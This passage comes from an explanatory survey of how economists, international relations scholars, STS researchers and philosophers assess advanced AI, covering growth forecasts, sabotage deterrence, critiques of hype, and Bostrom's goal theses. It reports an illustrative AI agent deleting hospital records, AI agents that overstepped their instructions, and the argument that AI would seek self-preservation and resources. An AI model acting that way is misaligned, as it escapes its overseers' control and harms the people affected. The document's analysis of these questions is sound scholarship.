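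Investment also makes the growth figures harder to interpret. Axios (November 2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the government had revised growth up partly because of business spending on AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, even if nobody ever makes good use of its computers. So the 4.3 percent figure is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but only weak evidence that it already is.

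Studies of employment also conflict. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues review the main ones in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis found that employment in exposed American sectors lagged but wages did not fall. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

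Workers' share of income has fallen, as models of automation predict. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But other factors also affect this share, including the market power of large companies, so the decline cannot show how much AI has contributed.

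### Assumptions from other fields

Economists have contributory expertise in most of these calculations, but not in the most important assumption, which is what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI came from judgments about GPT-4, and his figure of 23 percent for the exposed tasks that firms would find profitable to automate came from research on machine vision. Neither figure measures the agents of 2026. The formula is still useful, but it needs current inputs to give a current result.

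The explosive-growth models depend on other fields even more. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could grow by more than 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology if the hardware for one AI worker cost no more than about $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its income. They get the $15,000 figure by combining 2023 hardware prices with Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17, the hardware would cost $1.5 million, and even an economy that saved all its income would grow by less than 30 percent a year. Cheaper hardware would make such growth easier to reach, but Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that software as efficient as a brain exists.

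Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive, so better forecasts of capability would resolve only part of the disagreement. The effects are hard to predict partly because economists built their models on two centuries in which machines replaced some labour but never made people unnecessary. Growth was roughly constant in that period, and workers kept a fairly stable share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against high confidence because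 predicting explosive growth means extending economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

The warning applies equally to forecasts of slow growth. Estimates of σ describe an economy in which human work limits production. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, σ no longer holds back growth once machines can do every task, because production no longer depends on human work. The history of a single industry can't settle the matter either. Machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries without making growth explode, but people could eat only so much, and the workers moved to factories and offices. If AI could do every job, people would not be needed in any other work, and there is no past case of automation like that.

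## International relations scholars: AI as a source of state power

If AI made one country's economy grow much faster than its rivals', it would change which states could afford the strongest armed forces. Scholars of international relations, who study how states deal with one another, start from that possibility and ask what governments will do because of AI or their beliefs about it. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is a year from a decisive weapon may attack as readily as one that is right. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, the editors expect the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI comes closer.

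### Who gains when a technology spreads

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why some military innovations spread faster than others. The speed depends on how much an innovation costs and how much it forces an organisation to change. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but few navies ever built large carrier fleets, because the ships were expensive and officers had to rethink naval warfare around aircraft. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while newer groups with fewer settled habits did. Horowitz expects the first adopter to keep its lead longest when an innovation is expensive and also requires major organisational change.

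Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. The lasting advantage may therefore come from reorganising to use AI. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the former intelligence official Aaron Estes argues that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and integration with command systems matter more than model quality. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, calls the American–Chinese contest an "adoption competition". He says that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, according to Rodriguez. But that figure understates the US effort, because private companies pay for most AI development.

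Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, applied a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a state rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. In an older theory, it rises by dominating invention in a new industry and collecting the early profits. A general-purpose technology improves over time and is used across most of the economy. Spreading it takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs.

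| Period | General-purpose technology | Industries the older theory stresses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Iron machinery | Cotton textiles, where Britain led | Britain pulled ahead as many industries adopted machinery |
| 1870–1914 | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Chemicals, where Germany led | The United States became the leading economy |
| 1960–2000 | Computers | Consumer electronics and memory chips, where Japan excelled | Japan did not overtake the United States |

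Ding tested the two theories where their predictions differ. Under the older theory, the gains should come early, in a few industries, to the country that invents the most, whereas under his they should come late and in many industries. He used historical records to trace when and in which industries productivity rose in each case, and what kind of training the engineers had. The second case separates the theories best, because Germany had the stronger chemical industry while the United States standardised parts such as screws and trained more mechanical engineers. Ding also compared countries statistically and found that computers spread faster where software engineering education was stronger.

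The theory rests on only three cases, and a shortage of engineers will matter less if AI agents can adapt software to a firm's needs themselves. The theory also concerns long-run economic power, so it explains little about a sudden military advantage.

### The security dilemma

No world government exists to protect states from each other, so each state arms itself. Its neighbours can't be sure why it is arming, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less safe even if none wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of this "security dilemma" depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell defences, such as fortresses, from offensive weapons. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the same weapons serve both purposes.

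A government can use an AI model that finds software flaws to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, and an outsider who learns that it has the model cannot tell which it intends. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that Anthropic's Mythos found flaws that the best human experts had missed. According to CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used AI agents to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an operation.

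It is less clear that attackers will gain more than defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, concludes that the net advantage will vary between tools and that decisions about research and deployment can change it. A large software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, but a hospital with old machines has to wait for patches and install them everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

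Speed could make the dilemma worse even if neither side has an advantage. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, that armed forces may delegate decisions to machines because their opponents have. He compares the danger to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. A "flash war" could escalate before a commander understood what had started it.

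### Why a declining state might attack

States could in theory avoid most wars by agreeing on the terms a war would have produced, since both sides would avoid the losses of fighting. James Fearon and Robert Powell showed how a "commitment problem" can make such a bargain fail when power is shifting. The rising state would have to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was strong.

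Suppose that states A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region, for ten years. A would win a war today with probability p, and fighting would cost it c a year. If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole prize in the first year. From the second year B is stronger, and A can expect only a share q, in line with its reduced strength. Over N years, A does better by attacking now if

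N(p − c) > 1 + (N − 1)q

With N = 10, p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, attacking is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 to A. If B's new technology will reduce A's share to 0.1, waiting is worth 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so A attacks. An equal split for all ten years would give each state 5, which is more than either could expect from war, but A can't trust B to honour it.

The result changes with what A believes about the technology:

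| A's belief | Value of waiting | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Its share will fall to 0.1 for good | 1.9 | Yes |
| Its share will fall to 0.4 for good | 4.6 | No |
| There is a 75% chance of a fall to 0.1, otherwise no change | 2.8 | Yes |
| There is a 25% chance of a fall to 0.1, otherwise no change | 4.6 | No |
| Its share will fall to 0.1 for two years and then recover to 0.5 | 4.7 | No |

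With these numbers, A attacks if it puts the chance of a permanent fall above about 42 percent, or if it is certain of the fall and expects B's lead to last at least four years. A gradual decline is less dangerous because A loses little by waiting another year to decide.

The formula describes an incentive that governments often resist. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that great powers facing such shifts have "sometimes" started preventive wars. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969 and decided against it.

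### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI came from outside the field. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if one state built such a system, it could dominate its rivals, or endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. They conclude that rivals would sabotage a threatening project before it succeeded, and that states which expect this will hold back. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

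The sabotage could start with a covert attack that corrupts a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres or power stations. Covert action makes the commitment problem worse. If sabotage were certain to work and reduced A's payoff by only 0.02 a year instead of 0.1, it would be worth 4.8 in the example above, and A would choose sabotage if it thought the chance of a permanent fall was above about 19 percent.

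*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff a possible default outcome, but says it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to disrupt it. The paper cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but also that sabotage does not always stop them, since Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges and North Korea went on building nuclear weapons. Nazi Germany and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

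AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a new model, and a better algorithm may not require a new building. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

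The red line, the point at which a rival would act, is no easier to define. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal for RAND soon after it appeared, and strategists have argued about the threshold since. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasizes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help. But automation of research is a matter of degree, and it is hard to measure. METR, a specialist evaluator, gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate for Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is that uncertain about an American company, a Chinese intelligence agency is unlikely to know exactly when the company crosses a line.

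Escalation could also get worse over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, and considers this better than a race. But it points out that AI may improve surveillance and computer security until covert sabotage no longer works. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses their framework. They say governments can still choose whether to add stabilising measures, such as telling one another in advance how they would escalate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting the theory would remove the danger, but it doesn't solve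 the problem of visibility, because a government that has communicated its threat clearly still has to know when to carry it out. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says the whole scheme rests on the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination.

People who favour racing often share that premise. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that an AI race would be more dangerous than the nuclear one (discussed in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*). The more decisive a government expects superintelligence to be, the more reason it has to race, but its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop it by force.

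### How well the nuclear comparison fits

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | Use of a weapon | Development of a technology |
| How a rival detects it | Satellites and radar register missile launches | Data centres are visible, but methods and results are not |
| Effect of carrying out the threat | Destruction of cities | Delay, perhaps of months |
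| Whether the target can block it | Hidden submarines make retaliation almost certain | Better security and spare copies may defeat it |
| Cost to the state that carries it out | Probably its own destruction | Low if the sabotage stays secret |
| Who runs the target | Governments and armed forces | Mostly private companies |

In both arrangements, each side remains vulnerable to the other, but most of the differences between them make deterrence by sabotage less stable. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that governments have every reason to avoid provoking it, and nobody carries it out lightly. Sabotage is less drastic, so a government might try it on weak evidence and a determined rival might risk provoking it. One advantage is that a mistaken cyberattack on a data centre would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. A closer parallel to deterrence by sabotage is the period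 before a rival acquires nuclear weapons, when governments have to decide whether to bomb its reactors.

### What security experts expect

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents estimated how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Some 46 percent expected concentration and 54 percent wide diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, a question for computer scientists.

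The majority expecting diffusion came from the oldest respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, while the published figures imply about 57 percent among those aged 35 to 64. Only 28 percent of the 232 people who named their field chose international relations or security, and 17 percent chose AI or computer science. Among all respondents, 73 percent rated their knowledge of international relations as good or deep, but only 39 percent said the same about technical developments in AI.

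They agreed much more about politics. Over 80 percent expected international rules for AI to have little coherence, and 53 percent thought a US–China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities further. Respondents also thought military use of AI would make war between great powers more likely, through faster cyberattacks, rushed decisions and loss of control over autonomous systems.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Forecasters most often named critical infrastructure failures and cyberattacks as the cause, followed by military systems. The experts also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid,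 two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Both groups gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release, because both models were already out, but it was close to what the forecasters had in mind and came far sooner than their median date. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities have a weaker record on politics.

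### Chips, Taiwan and talks between Washington and Beijing

With the June order, the United States extended its policy on hardware to finished models. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules it has changed several times. The policy makes most sense if the country with the best model gains a lasting advantage. Ding's theory suggests a different reason for it. Firms also need chips to run AI, so a shortage would slow AI's spread through the Chinese economy.

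The controls have been only partly effective. According to The Cipher Brief, a congressional committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its models at least partly on restricted American chips. China's armed forces have since used DeepSeek to help modernise their medical services. This fits Horowitz's expectation that cheap copies spread easily, although hospital administration is a much easier use than commanding troops in battle.

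Chip controls may also increase the danger of preventive action. If they work well enough to convince Chinese leaders that their country will fall permanently behind, those leaders are in A's position. Taiwan makes this a practical concern, since its factories produce most of the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies use. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ranked the Taiwan Strait first among its risks for 2026. Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* judged a US–China crisis over the island unlikely that year, which is compatible with CISS's ranking because an unlikely event can still be the most serious risk.

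The United States and China can agree on narrow points. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Hendrix (2026) chaired a discussion of what AI governance now requires, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, two weeks before the summit planned for September 2026. Respondents to the Council's survey considered a deal between the two countries the most likely first step towards binding international rules. Letting each country inspect the other's largest data centres would directly address the problem of visibility, but would reveal little about new algorithms.

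### Technical assumptions the field cannot check

An essay from *Foreign Affairs*, reposted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identifies three disputes behind most AI strategies: whether AI is approaching superintelligence or will advance unevenly, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is determined to win the race at the frontier. China specialists can investigate the third. The first two are technical questions, and their answers determine which of the field's theories applies.

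If AI spreads through the economy over decades, power shifts slowly, states have time to bargain, and Ding's advice to train more engineers is sound. If AI produces a sudden and permanent advantage, Ding's cases are poor precedents and the incentive to attack or sabotage is strong. If it produces a sudden advantage that rivals can match within months, the commitment problem is much less severe, unless the leader can use those months to disable its rivals' projects. The security dilemma depends less on these assumptions, because it already applies to the hacking tools and military software that states have.

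Strategists have no independent way to find out which case is coming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that governments need to be able to evaluate claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on companies' assurances. In a February 2026 paper on international security, OpenAI warned that no institution has prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade". OpenAI declined to predict whether or when that would happen, and listed technical uncertainties for AI developers to resolve first.

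## Science and technology studies: who gets to define the problem

Strategists often depend on AI companies to tell them what AI will be able to do, so it matters why people believe those companies. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how scientific and technical claims gain authority, and how technologies and institutions shape each other. They interview engineers, observe laboratories and trace how a phrase used by a company or campaign ends up in law. In a typical case, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning from the May 2023 extinction statement to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* A computer scientist would ask whether the warning was correct, while an STS scholar would also ask why one sentence had so much influence and whose concerns received less attention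 as a result.

### Who acts when an AI system acts

STS scholars object to the many accounts of catastrophic risk that picture AI as an agent that might escape human control. They argue that an AI system acts only as part of an arrangement of companies, workers, data and machines, so a sentence with "the AI" as its subject leaves out the people who made the decisions.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thinks the problem starts with the term "AI". In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), she asked how AI had come to seem a single, settled thing when so much else about it is disputed. She argued that controversy reinforces this impression, because people who argue over whether AI will save or ruin the world all assume that it is a single thing, and that shared assumption helps to attract further investment. Suchman does not deny that the techniques exist, but she wants researchers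 to study particular systems, where they operate and what they do there.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a week of a hospital's appointments while tidying a database. Here are two descriptions of the same event:

| | AI as an agent | AI as an arrangement of people and machines |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent deleted the appointments | A manager let the agent delete records after cutting the staff who used to check them |
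| What to investigate | The model's training and its behaviour under test | The supplier's contract, the permissions and the missing backup |
| Who could prevent a repeat | The model's developer | The hospital, the supplier and the regulator as well |
| What the description helps to predict | What the agent would do with similar permissions elsewhere | Which organisations will grant such permissions |

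Both descriptions are accurate. Farrell and Shalizi apply the second to chatbots in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their description, the model connects its user with the people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing with "just the machine".

But a system's measured behaviour does not depend on what anyone calls it. A tester who counts how often a model exceeds its permissions will get the same number whether she thinks of the model as an agent or as an assemblage of people, and she could not get that number by studying the hospital's contracts. Understanding the cases in which OpenAI's agents overstepped their instructions requires both testing the agents and studying the arrangements around them, because the agents did something unexpected and people had given them the access to do it.

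Bareis and his co-authors looked for the second kind of description in academic work on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or politics that AI development depends on. Many defined dangerous AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable number relied on consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Others gave precise probabilities, including one that suggested language agents could cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and his colleagues argue, convincingly in this case, that such figures make speculation look objective.

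The sample in their review limits the conclusion, because the search terms included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which favour papers that already picture AI as a threat in itself. They acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere. Many of the forecasters who take the danger most seriously also publish elsewhere. Cotra based her forecast on hardware prices and spending, and Hendrycks's evolutionary argument is about competition between companies and between armies. The complaint fairly describes much of the academic literature up to 2024, but the case for catastrophic risk does not have to ignore money or chips.

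### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

A forecast can attract money, skilled staff and political support, which make it more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) uses this idea, from a branch of STS called the sociology of expectations, to analyse essays by AGI developers. Forecasts can also have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment and alarming ones may provoke regulation. A warning that led governments to prevent a disaster would look mistaken afterwards.

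Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted from a graph with five points that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, to 65,000. Mollick (2006) explains in *Establishing Moore's Law* that this was originally a forecast about cost. Moore extrapolated the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest at a given time. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely.

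The forecast proved quite accurate, but in 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two, and journalists often give it as 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, every 18 months by about 100, and every two years by 32. The industry also began applying the law mainly to memory chips, which were the densest. Mollick concludes that the law seemed accurate because people kept replacing it with new versions.

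Moore's law still influenced what companies did. The historian Cyrus Mody explains how in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*. Chip makers rely on many suppliers of tools and materials, who must plan years ahead without full knowledge of one another's work. With a shared target, each company can anticipate what the others will be ready for, and each keeps to the schedule because it expects its competitors to do so. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates deliberately promoted the law and set up the industry's official roadmaps, because Intel could not keep pace unless its suppliers did. Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

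However, the industry's confidence could not overcome physical limits. Moore's 1975 revision assumed that a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, would soon be widely available, but the device failed commercially because natural background radiation interfered with it.

The same distinction applies to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investments, so belief in the laws helps fund the next test of them. A tenfold increase in spending on computation takes 3.3 years if spending doubles every year, but 1.7 years if enthusiasm makes it quadruple every year. Belief can therefore make a model arrive many months sooner, but it cannot change how well the model performs once trained. The relationship between scale and performance has held while models grew a millionfold, which would be very hard to explain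 by expectations alone. Commercial success is less predictable. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws.

Expectations about AI have probably had their largest effect on competition. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of the hype around ChatGPT, traces the hopes and fears about AI to experts in the field, from the early 1950s onwards. According to the study, races between states began after governments adopted these stories. Fisher and Severini likewise argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A government that cites the race as proof that AGI is near may therefore be citing a result of earlier predictions.

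*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of AGI keep investment flowing because they are too vague and distant for anyone to check. This describes many executives' speeches well, but not the work of forecasters who define their terms and give a year, as the AI Futures Project does, since their errors will be public.

### Hype, its critics and the argument from motives

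Critics can spread hype too. Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and turns the promises into threats. For example, a critic who says that targeted advertising controls people's minds is repeating what the advertising company tells its customers. Vinsel discussed the term on a podcast from Vice, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote that researchers who denounce technological harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, instead of the technologies now hurting people.

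That second charge is somewhat weaker for AI now that many businesses use it. As for the first, a warning is hype only if the ability it describes is missing or exaggerated. Anthropic benefits when people hear that its model finds software flaws that experts missed, but the model did find them. Vinsel's term is a reminder to check such claims, which is a job for testers.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna focus on whose interests claims about AI serve. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of different techniques. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of doom both make the product look powerful and help employers who want to replace workers or pay them less. Bender told KQED that when people worry that students will be "left behind", she asks where everybody is going. She also said that the technology "doesn't do what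 it's being sold to do". That is no longer a good general description of systems that finish a day's programming and prove famous conjectures. Her question about students is harder to dismiss, because a machine's ability to write an essay does not mean that a student should use it to write one.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements whose ideas they see behind the AI industry. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In a 2024 paper, summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI and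 that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label groups together people who disagree profoundly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may not notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But many people accept one of the seven beliefs without the others, and Brennan thinks the main disagreement is factual, about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon.

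Brennan is right about this. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so people can take such a risk seriously without valuing unborn generations, let alone accepting eugenics. A belief's origin also doesn't show that it is false. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a eugenicist, and medical researchers still use methods he developed. People's motives and ideas are better evidence of which questions they neglect than of whether their beliefs are false. A community drawn mostly from one background may examine some dangers closely and overlook others.

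Research within STS also raises doubts about how much ideology explains. An ethnographic study of startups in STS Italia's *Panel 11* (2025) found that the need to survive under speculative finance drove people at every level of the industry more than techno-utopian ideas did. If that holds for the large AI developers, changing how investors finance them would change their behavior more than exposing their philosophy would.

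### Who should be most confident?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he proposed a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is fairly high among people closely involved in producing the knowledge, lowest among committed users who did not produce it, and highest among outsiders who distrust the programme or favour a rival technology.

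| Position | Missile accuracy | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the knowledge | Guidance engineers | People who design and run tests |
| Uses it and is committed to the programme | Officials who plan around the missile | Managers and investors who have bet on AI |
| Distrusts the programme or prefers another | Supporters of bombers | Critics of the AI industry |

Direct evidence for such a trough in AI is thin, partly because surveys tend to measure optimism rather than confidence. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33 percent of AI practitioners and 10 percent of the public had favourable views of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, the corresponding figures were 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public. Practitioners are clearly more hopeful, but these figures don't measure how confident they are in their views. *Subjective Experience in AI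 Systems* (2025) did measure confidence, and 520 AI researchers averaged 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the questions were about machine experience, a subject on which building models gives researchers little special knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, all of whom had technical training or experience, so it could not show how confident investors or ministers are.

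METR's estimates of AI progress fit this pattern. METR gives them wide ranges, yet other forecasters moved their dates because of a single estimate. Certainty can also grow when experts present results to an audience. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes Virginia Leavell's finding that experts who over-amplify the output of AI tools risk creating "dangerous illusions of certainty".

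MacKenzie's categories overlap in AI. The head of an AI company is close to the research and also has a product to sell. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a similar overlap in 2005 among climate modellers, some of whom were too attached to their models to be the best judges of them. A person's position also depends on the claim, since an engineer who is close to the evidence on scaling laws may be far from the evidence on unemployment.

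The trough therefore gives policymakers a reason to discount confident statements from people one step removed from the evidence, and to ask the testers for their error margins. It is not a reason to prefer forecasts of slow progress to forecasts of fast progress, because greater uncertainty makes surprises in both directions more likely.

### Few predictions to score

STS scholars seldom make forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. Farrell and Shalizi, who want STS to work with computer science, write that it is "impossible to predict the consequences" of AI, though people can map them as they happen. They may be right, but a government deciding today whether to approve power stations for data centres has to act on some expectation. Scholars who decline to state one cannot show that their judgment is better than anyone else's.

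Some ideas in science and technology studies imply predictions. If expectations drive AI progress, investment and hiring should fall when prominent forecasters push back their dates, even if test results have not changed. If the certainty trough exists in AI, investors should give narrower ranges than testers when both answer the same question. Researchers could check either prediction within a few years.

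The field's most practical contribution is a set of questions to ask about a forecast, which Bareis and his co-authors offer as a checklist. Does the writer switch from AI to AGI partway through? Does the argument deal with ownership, infrastructure and regulation? Does the writer or the writer's employer gain from the attention? If a company warns that its next model will be dangerous, a reader using these questions would look for independent tests and for the people who can decide whether to release it. The last question also applies to STS scholars, since the review calls for more work on AI risk from the humanities and social sciences.

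## Philosophers: arguments about the goals of advanced AI

Philosophers ask whether a claim about dangerous AI follows from its premises, while scholars of science and technology ask who makes the claim and what they gain from it. Philosophers took up the subject before there were advanced AI systems to observe, so they had to state assumptions about such systems and check what followed.

Most of the later debate goes back to two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal could still cause harm unless its designers took care to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into two theses.

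### Two theses about goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligent machine could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which gets better at losing as it improves, without ever concluding that it should win.

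Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine might lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a theoretical agent that could pursue essentially any goal but is impractical to build.

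The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligent system could have alien goals. People often infer that it probably would, but that depends on how developers build it. Similarly, a brilliant surgeon could hate her patients, but we can't infer from this how many surgeons do. Bostrom guessed that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to give a machine than human-like values. Language models fit that guess poorly because they learn human moral concepts from text before anyone gives them a task.

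Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking its count. The argument doesn't require an evolved drive for power. Bostrom compares these intermediate goals to filing a tax return, which most people do without feeling any urge to.

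He also set limits on the thesis. An agent with equally strong rivals, or without easy ways to expand, might gain nothing by seeking more resources. And knowing that an agent wants resources is not enough to predict what it will do to get them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

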